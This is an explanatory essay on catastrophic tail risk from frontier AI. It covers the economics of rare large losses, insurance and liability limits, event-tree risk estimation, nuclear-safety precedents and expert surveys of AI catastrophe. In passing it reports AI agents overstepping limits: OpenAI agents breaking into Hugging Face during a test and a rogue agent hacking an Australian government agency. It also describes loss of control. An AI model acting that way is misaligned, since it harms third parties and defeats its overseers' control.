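# Catastrophic tail risk from frontier AI and the limits of market-based regulation

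## How a catastrophic tail risk differs from an ordinary commercial risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the harm their products do is of a kind that businesses have long known how to handle, such as wrong advice, lost data and copied books. An AI system could also help someone make a biological weapon or bring down a country's power grid, and the damage could exceed everything its developer owns, though such events may be very unlikely. The ordinary checks on business (customers' choices, lawsuits, insurance and repairs after accidents) work tolerably well for everyday faults but poorly for rare disasters, mostly for economic reasons. Two hypothetical companies illustrate these reasons.

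### Two companies with the same expected loss

In the routine case, a company sells an AI system that other businesses use to keep accounts and deal with the public. The system makes mistakes, and no mistake makes another more likely. Each year these mistakes cost about 10,000 people and firms outside the company an average of $100,000 each, or about $1 billion in total.

The other company, which is the tail case, sells a system that harms nobody in nearly every year. Each year, however, the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs outsiders $1 trillion. Economists compare risks by their expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss times its size, summed over all possible losses. Here the expected loss is again $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion). The figures for both companies are hypothetical.

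The two risks have the same average yearly cost but differ greatly in standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a year's result strays from the average. When independent claims arrive at random, the standard deviation of their number is the square root of the average number, so an average of 10,000 claims a year has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100 claims. At a fixed $100,000 each, that is $10 million, or 1% of the yearly cost. The figure would be somewhat higher if claim sizes varied widely (about $14 million if they follow an exponential distribution), but the difference hardly matters to a company that expects to pay $1 billion. For a single loss L with probability p, the standard deviation is L × √(p(1 − p)), which is about $32 billion in the tail case, more than thirty times the mean.

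| | Routine case | Tail case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation | about $10 million | about $32 billion |
| Usual result in a year | close to $1 billion | no loss |
| Result in the worst year of a thousand | about $1.03 billion | $1 trillion |
| Chance of ten years without a loss | practically zero | 99% |

The tail company has a 0.999 chance of avoiding a catastrophe each year, and raising that to the tenth power gives the 99%. Even over a century it has a 90% chance of avoiding one, and an observer would have to wait almost 700 years for an even chance of seeing it happen.

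A planner who cared only about average losses would rightly spend the same amount to prevent either one. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the expected loss in both cases. It saves an average of $500 million a year, so both companies should buy it. The routine company will see thousands fewer claims within the first year. After ten years, the tail company will have spent $1 billion and will almost certainly have the same record as a rival that spent nothing. The main difference between the two cases is therefore the pressure on the company to buy the safeguard, rather than how much the safeguard is worth.

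A *tail risk* is a risk whose expected loss comes mostly from rare, very large events. The tail is the thin far end of a graph that plots losses by size. Real risks are rarely all-or-nothing. Losses come in many sizes, and larger ones are usually less likely. In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, the probability falls so slowly as size grows that extreme losses dominate the average and past averages are a poor guide. If losses follow a light-tailed exponential distribution, the largest 1% account for under 6% of the total. Under a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model, with an exponent of 1.2, they account for about 46%. An analyst with a record of fifty losses from this Pareto distribution has a 60% chance of having seen none from the top 1%, and will then estimate the average far too low.

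An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a bookkeeping system loses its buyer's records, the buyer can complain to the seller, but if it empties a stranger's account, the loss falls on someone whom neither party had any reason to consider when setting the price. Some of the routine company's losses are externalities, but nearly all of the tail company's are, because a trillion-dollar catastrophe would harm far more people than its customers.

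*Correlated losses* strike many policyholders at once, so pooling does not spread them. Suppose the routine company has a million customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, about 10,000 customers lose a total of about $1 billion each year. If instead a flaw in the shared model hits every customer at once, once in a hundred years on average, each customer's risk and the expected yearly loss are unchanged, but the company's customers lose $100 billion in a single year. AI companies normally sell many customers the use of the same model, which creates this kind of correlation. Losses can also spread between companies. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's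 reputation.

### How markets govern the routine case

Customers are the most immediate check on a developer. A business whose AI bookkeeper keeps misdirecting payments will complain, demand a discount and eventually change supplier, and other buyers will hear about it. The developer loses sales roughly in proportion to how bad its product is, and no official has to define what counts as bad. This works only if buyers can see the fault, or at least hear of it, before they choose. They must also have a reason to care, which they do when the harm falls on them or on clients they want to keep.

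Courts can penalize companies for harms that customers would overlook. A company that has to pay for each $100,000 mistake will spend on prevention until another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of damages, which is also where society would want it to stop. The sums can be large, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in 2025 that Anthropic was using its own money to help fund a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But the argument that liability leads to the right amount of prevention assumes rational firms, good information and working courts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists what undermines this in practice, including races between competitors, hopes of a government bailout and overconfidence. First on the list is a firm without enough assets to pay, which would not bear the full damages a court orders.

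Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium. With a record of last year's 10,000 claims, an insurer can charge the routine company its $1 billion plus expenses and profit, and an additional reserve of about $31 million will cover all but the worst year in a thousand. Because the insurer's own money is then at stake, it has reason to monitor its client. It can charge careless firms more, make them bear the first part of each loss, inspect their practices, or refuse cover altogether. All of this requires a loss record for setting the price and losses independent enough to pool. These conditions are hard to meet at present even for fairly ordinary AI claims. The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks while facing lawsuits that could run into billions.

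Correction after accidents is the slowest check and perhaps the most underrated. The routine company sees about 833 claims in an ordinary month, with a standard deviation of about 29. If a faulty update raises the rate by a tenth, some 83 extra claims appear, nearly three standard deviations above normal, and a competent analyst will suspect the update within weeks. The company withdraws it after about $8 million of additional damage, and a regulator can turn the lesson into a rule for everyone else. If an update instead doubles the tail company's yearly chance of catastrophe to 1 in 500, the probability of a decade without one drops from 99% to 98%, and nobody could detect that from the accident record. Correction after accidents works only if the first accident is small enough that the lesson justifies the harm, and if it leaves someone able to learn from it.

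Trout draws a similar distinction from theory. He argues that market forces reinforce liability for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own users, but discipline firms too little over catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties. He favours compulsory catastrophe insurance for AI developers and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so his proposal deserves more suspicion than his argument about market forces, which rests on fairly standard economics.

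### The main routes to catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official survey of which AI harms could belong to the tail. It reviews the science and has an advisory panel from more than thirty countries and international organisations. It considers evidence published before December 2025, and there have been new developments since then on two of the three routes below.

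The first is biological and chemical weapons. AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build such weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hinder novices.

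Large cyberattacks are another route to catastrophe. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations, and a sufficiently capable system could attack the networks behind hospitals, banks or power supplies. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. One of them needed just over five hours for a test that had taken five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulation had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in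 AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A successful break-in is not itself a catastrophe, but the result removes one reason for thinking a catastrophe is out of reach.

The remaining route is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. By September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel sounded more concerned. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three were now present together in a real system, according to Hindustan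 Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

Part of the change comes from different definitions. The Safety Report reserved "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, while the UN panel applied the term wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People ended the Hugging Face attack, so it does not meet the stricter definition. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, so the two assessments are not fully independent. AISI's leadership took a similar view in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems, and they conceded that their forecast of faster AI progress was conjecture.

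### Harm to people who had no say

These risks are global because the harm can cross borders and reach people who neither bought the system nor approved it. A pathogen can spread between countries, and an intruder in one country can break into computers in another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a small example that has already occurred. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency that June. Australians who depend on that agency were not parties to any sale, and they had no vote on the American rules under which OpenAI trains its models.

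The same point applies to governments. Suppose a quarter of the tail company's $1 trillion loss would fall in its home country. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses sees an expected cost of $250 million a year instead of $1 billion, so it will think a $400 million safeguard is too expensive, even though the world as a whole would gain from it.

### Three grades of severity

The word "catastrophe" covers events so different in size that an argument about one may not apply to another. A larger insurance pool would help with a $5 billion disaster, but it would make little difference to a $1 trillion one and none to human extinction. Legal definitions set their own thresholds, but for economic analysis it is more useful to group catastrophes by who could still pay for the damage.

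*Insurable disasters* are the mildest grade of catastrophe. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for building an AI insurance market, insurers use "catastrophic" for improbable losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The proposal estimates that private insurers could bear a loss in the low tens of billions, with some strain. It describes larger, "societal-scale" events, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as almost uninsurable by private markets.

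The tail case belongs to the next category, *losses beyond any firm's means*. Anthropic's S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, appeared in October 2026. The company had $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share sale in November was to raise about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together that is some $210 billion, about a fifth of the loss in the tail case.

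Anthropic could not rely on its stock market value to compensate the victims, even though that value was around $2 trillion after its first day of trading, twice what they would need. The value depends on investors' hopes for future profits, and it would collapse just as the claims arrived if the company had caused the worst industrial disaster in history. A start-up with $50 million in the bank would reach the same limit at a far smaller loss, one that an insurer could easily have covered.

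Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies about to sell shares disclose even unlikely risks, so the warning is poor evidence that such an incident is likely. But its description of what insurance could cover matches the insurers' own account.

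*Extinction* is the last grade. No claimant would survive to sue and no insurer to pay, so a fine or a premium that depends on the event can neither compensate anyone nor deter anyone beforehand. The developer's owners and staff would still have a reason to be careful, because they would die with everybody else, a reason that the distant owner of a dangerous chemical plant does not have. But their own lives are a minute fraction of what would be lost, and a person may knowingly accept a small risk of death for a large enough reward, as test pilots and mountaineers do. Here they would also be imposing that risk on the other eight billion people, who would not receive the reward.

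## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened

The tail company's yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was an assumption. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a real developer, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale. Analysts can learn something from the absence of such catastrophes so far, from the steps that would precede one and from expert judgement, but some published figures are more precise than this evidence justifies.

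### What a clean record proves

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p in any one year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would have made that outcome less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

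Five developers that have each operated for five years have 25 developer-years between them. If none of them has caused a catastrophe, the formula rules out only risks above about 12% a year. The tail company would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that its annual risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000, and a company that claimed an annual risk below 1 in 10,000 would need 30,000.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a dangerous developer from a safe one. Suppose an observer thinks a developer's annual risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The chance of 25 years without a catastrophe is 78% at the higher risk and almost 100% at the lower, so after such a record the observer's probability that the developer is dangerous falls from 50% to 44%. An observer who started at 90% would still be at 88%. People who disagreed about the risk at the start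 will therefore still disagree, and they may both be reasonable.

Counting requests instead of years makes the risk per unit look smaller without making the coming year any safer. If frontier models have handled a billion requests without a catastrophe, the average risk per request is below about 3 in a billion. But if customers send another billion requests next year, the same record is compatible with an average of three catastrophes in that year.

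This assumes that every year repeats the same trial, which is roughly true of a dam. But AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and years without a catastrophe from a model that could not help design a pathogen are no evidence about a model that can. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line through the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the future systems that people worry about. The historical record would also show no human extinction however high the risk had been, because nobody would have survived to record one.

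### Building the probability from its steps

When there have been too few disasters to estimate their probability from past frequency, engineers can study the steps that lead to one. This approach is called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Its main tool is the *event tree*, which starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail.

In a hypothetical event tree for an attack on a power grid, attackers try to use a developer's model ten times a year. The model's safeguards stop nine in ten attempts. One in twenty of the remaining attempts leads to a break-in to the grid's control systems, and the grid's operators fail to contain one in fifty of those break-ins.

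| How the attempt ends | Calculation | Average number per year |
|---|---|---|
| The model's safeguards stop it | 10 × 0.9 | 9 |
| The model helps, but the attacker cannot break in | 10 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The attacker breaks in, but operators contain the damage | 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.98 | 0.049 |
| The grid goes down | 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.001 |

The bottom row gives the tail case's probability, 1 in 1,000. No one could measure it directly, but an analyst could check the rows above it, which cover more frequent events. Attackers get help from the model about once a year and break in about once every twenty years. The tree also helps a safety team decide what to fund. Halving any one of the three failure rates halves the chance of disaster, so the team can look for the one that is cheapest to halve.

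A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The model's safeguards might fail because the attacker tricks the model (8% of attempts) or because the attacker is using a stolen copy with the safeguards removed (2%). Either is enough, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts the overlap to get 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0984, or about one in ten. If a failure needed both causes, the analyst would multiply the probabilities.

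Multiplying probabilities along a tree is correct only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose one attempt in fifty comes from an elite team that beats every barrier half the time, and the other attackers are just weak enough to leave each barrier's average failure rate unchanged. An analyst who multiplies the averages will still report 0.1% a year, but the true figure is about 2.5%, because attackers who get past the first barrier are more likely than the average attacker to get past the others.

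### How the method fared in nuclear power

The best-known test of the method comes from nuclear power. When Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, proposed calculating the risk of a reactor accident this way, Stephen Hanauer of the US Atomic Energy Commission was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

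They went ahead, and the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

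Two reviews found the study overconfident. According to the NRC's account, a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that it had greatly understated the error bounds. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was probably too high by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

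In January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not regard the overall estimate as reliable, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. In March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators mishandled a small loss of coolant. Whether or not its overall estimate was sound, the study had described the route to this accident rather well. It had said that a small leak was a more likely cause of trouble than a large one, and that analysts had to allow for human error.

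By 2012, there was enough operating experience to compare forecasts of reactor accidents with what had happened. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident or three. Even a cautious forecast of 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years would have predicted only about one.

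This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it is fairer to count them as one accident. That leaves three accidents, and when one is expected, three or more will occur by chance about 8% of the time. One of the three was at Chernobyl, where the reactor was a Soviet design very different from the American reactors that Rasmussen's team examined. The engineers' estimate for meltdowns in general may have been wrong by a factor of a few.

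They did much worse with the most expensive accidents. According to the same paper, estimates of how often nuclear accidents would cost more than $1 billion were too low by about a factor of 100. These accidents also account for most of the total cost. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) attributes nearly 60% of the cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 to Fukushima alone.

Some of the errors came from analysts' assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that plant risk studies assumed that ageing did no damage, that pressure vessels could not fail, and that workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed. The *Reactor Safety Study* called the risk from tsunamis negligible because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant with a wave much higher than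 its designers had allowed for.

### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

A risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes account of this, where X is the catastrophe:

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, while the possibility of a sound one contributes just under one in a billion. A reader of the report should believe the risk is about a thousand times higher than stated, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility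 of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on them.

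Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw in a risk analysis by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. An analyst who is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations should put the chance of a flaw at 7%. The mistake at Fukushima was in the model's assumption about the height of the wave, so the theory and the calculations could both have been correct.

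The correction matters most for very small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure, though the collider may well be safe. By contrast, Ord and colleagues note that the correction might move an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

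Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk is estimated at one in a billion, correcting nearly any mistake will raise the estimate, because it has almost no room to fall. They add that a second, independent argument helps by reducing the chance that both are wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A developer would struggle to achieve that independence if the same staff wrote both arguments from the same tests.

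A better objection is that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is a guess. It is roughly the probability a person would have given before hearing the argument, and people differ greatly about that. Even so, the formula limits how far any safety argument can lower someone's estimate of the risk. Someone who put the risk at 5% before hearing the developer's argument, and who sees a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, cannot consistently estimate it at less than 1 in 2,000, however small the number in the developer's report.

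### Models of AI risk

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that traditional probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. The calculation treats any failure they leave out as having zero probability. Frontier AI is harder to analyse this way than a reactor, which has known parts and a single purpose. A general-purpose AI model works in settings that its developer never foresaw and can fail in ways that hide the error.

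*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposes a systematic search for paths to harm that an assessment might otherwise miss. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the parts of society it could affect, and trace paths from these to serious harm. They then place each risk in a band of likelihood and severity, record the assumptions behind it, and combine the results in a "risk report card". When data are poor, bands avoid the false precision of single numbers, although choosing a band still takes judgement.

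For cyberattacks, researchers have calculated estimates of the risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models for SaferAI, a research organisation. The models cover attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step of the attack, as in an event tree. If an AI system raised each of the four factors by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as large.

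The team first estimated yearly losses without AI. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve progressively harder tasks on two cybersecurity tests. Nine experts answered for one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks against smaller businesses. In this *Delphi study*, they gave estimates separately, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. Because this risk model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, the researchers used a language model to play five imaginary experts for the full set of risk models, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers.

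In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. An AI system that could solve all the test tasks would increase it much further. For the ransomware model, human experts predicted far larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The apparent reduction in losses in the other two models is also doubtful, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

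These models estimate dollars lost per year, mostly from kinds of attack that already happen, so they are closer to estimates of routine harm than of tail risk. Harms further into the tail offer less data to model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that biological weapons have no comparable record of past attacks, so estimates depend much more on experts reasoning about events that have never occurred. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) builds numerical models of catastrophic terrorism and of escalation between great powers, but not of loss of control, on the grounds that this would produce false precision.

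### What experts estimate

When researchers have no data from which to calculate a probability, they ask people who know the field. The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put the question to AI experts and to "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in predicting world events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reports the tournament's results.

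*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study. Each expert estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The figure below is for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards.

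| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 | Mean 21% |

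Most of the difference between the 21% and the 0.38% may come from the outcomes being estimated rather than from the experts. The Delphi study's financial threshold is a tenth of the tail case's loss, and Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert could expect AI to add $100 billion to that over five years without expecting anything that would ordinarily be called a catastrophe.

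The experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the risks probably overlap and nobody asked the experts about them jointly. When the experts assumed what the study calls "pragmatic mitigations", their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, though they may have had quite different safeguards in mind.

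Disagreement persists even when everyone answers the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites another study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), changes in wording can also shift the answers substantially, and no expert has a track record on advanced AI that would show whom to trust.

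Survey estimates also depend on who responds. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the audience gave an average of 50.5% on a question adapted from the researcher survey, about three times the researchers' average. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 language models. Since these models learn from human writing, their answer is better evidence of what people write about the risk than of the risk itself.

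Statements by individuals are even harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include many outcomes less severe than extinction, so his figure does not belong in the table.

Lohn thinks a single probability hides too much uncertainty. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. They might reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

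He suggests that experts give three numbers instead of one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they do not know. A probability of 25% could mean 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of none. It could also mean 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of none, and 99.6% ignorance. An expert who gives the first set of numbers has mostly made up their mind, while one who gives the second might change it completely after one good experiment.

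### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a devastating asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

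Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions cannot show whether to trust their estimates of rare risks. A forecaster who is otherwise perfect but never gives a probability below 1% would exaggerate every rarer risk, sometimes enormously. Yet under a standard scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell this forecaster from a perfect one, because rare events seldom affect the score. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. They also say that a democratic government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people may do.

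Their case is strong against the extinction figures in the table but much weaker against an event tree for an attack on a power grid, where people can test several of the steps. They are also less cautious about their own predictions. The AI as Normal Technology essay claims that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk, and a reader commenting beneath it asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

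The main reply is that a government has to act on some estimate of the probability, even if it declines to state one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever people have to choose, because doing nothing is one of the choices. If the whole AI industry could buy the tail company's $100 million safeguard, the purchase would pay for itself on average as long as the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe were above 1 in 5,000. A regulator who rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, and would need 15,000 years without a catastrophe to prove that from the record.

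Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the regulator may have other reasons, such as doubts about whether the safeguard works. That is fair, but the regulator still doesn't need a precise probability. It only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 5,000 a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below that threshold, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600, which is above it. But those figures are for extinction alone. Both groups should give a higher probability to a catastrophe that costs at least $1 trillion, because that category is much broader.

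Nuclear regulators make similarly limited use of numbers. The NRC disowned the *Reactor Safety Study*'s overall estimate but kept its method, and in the 1990s every American nuclear plant submitted its own risk assessment. The NRC now combines these probabilities with engineers' judgement. An engineer can use a tree to find a plant's weakest safeguard even if the final probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

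## Liability when damages exceed what the developer can pay

People injured by an AI system can sue, and a court can make the developer pay for the damage. The court can do this after the harm occurs, without the prior idea of the danger that a regulator needs before it can act. A developer that expects to be held liable has its own reason to estimate and reduce the risk, even if no official could quantify it. But a developer cannot pay more than it has, and the company in the tail scenario would owe $1 trillion in damages.

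### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), arguing that the choice depends on four factors. Liability does better when companies know more than regulators about a risk and how to reduce it, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. It also usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. Regulation does better when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when they might never be sued, perhaps because the victims are scattered or nobody can show who was responsible.

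Liability looks good for the routine company on all four counts. The company knows its own product, it can pay each $100,000 claim, and a customer whose bank account has been emptied knows whom to sue. The tail company also knows its product better than any official does, and it would face no lawsuits in 999 years out of 1,000. But it could not pay for a catastrophe, and the victims might struggle to prove their case.

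The argument from knowledge is stronger for AI because, by the time officials understand a system and write a rule for it, developers may have moved on to one that the rule does not fit. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) calls this a "pacing problem". For example, a rule that covers only models above a certain size will miss smaller models that later become just as dangerous.

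Shavell thought a government could use regulation and liability together. Regulation can set a minimum standard, and liability can give companies a reason to do better where they know more than the regulator. How much liability adds for a tail risk depends largely on how much the company stands to lose.

### How limited assets reduce care

A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award, a problem Shavell examined in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The damages it cannot pay give it no reason to be careful.

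In a simple version of his model, a company with assets A spends x a year on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that costs outsiders L. The company pays L or A, whichever is smaller, so it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

For the tail company, L is $1 trillion. Suppose that its yearly risk is

p(x) = 0.001 × e^(−x/$50 million)

In this hypothetical example, the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the company spends nothing, and every additional $35 million it spends halves the risk.

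The company will keep spending until another dollar of care saves it only a dollar of expected damages. On this curve, another dollar saves p(x) × min(L, A) ÷ $50 million. A company that could pay the whole $1 trillion starts with expected damages of $1 billion a year, so its first dollar of care saves $20. The saving falls to $1 when x reaches $50 million × ln 20, or about $150 million, which leaves a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year.

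A company with $100 billion faces expected damages of only $100 million before it spends anything on reducing the risk. The first dollar it spends lowers its expected damages by $2, and it stops spending at $50 million × ln 2, or about $35 million, which leaves a risk of 1 in 2,000. A company with $50 billion spends nothing, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar.

| Company's assets | Yearly spending on care | Remaining yearly risk | Outsiders' expected yearly loss |
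|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion or less | nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $35 million | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million |
| $237 billion | $78 million | about 1 in 4,700 | $211 million |
| $1 trillion or more | $150 million | 1 in 20,000 | $50 million |

If the company with $100 billion spent another $115 million, it would save outsiders an average of $450 million a year. It has no financial reason to do so, because most of the saving would go to people it could never have compensated.

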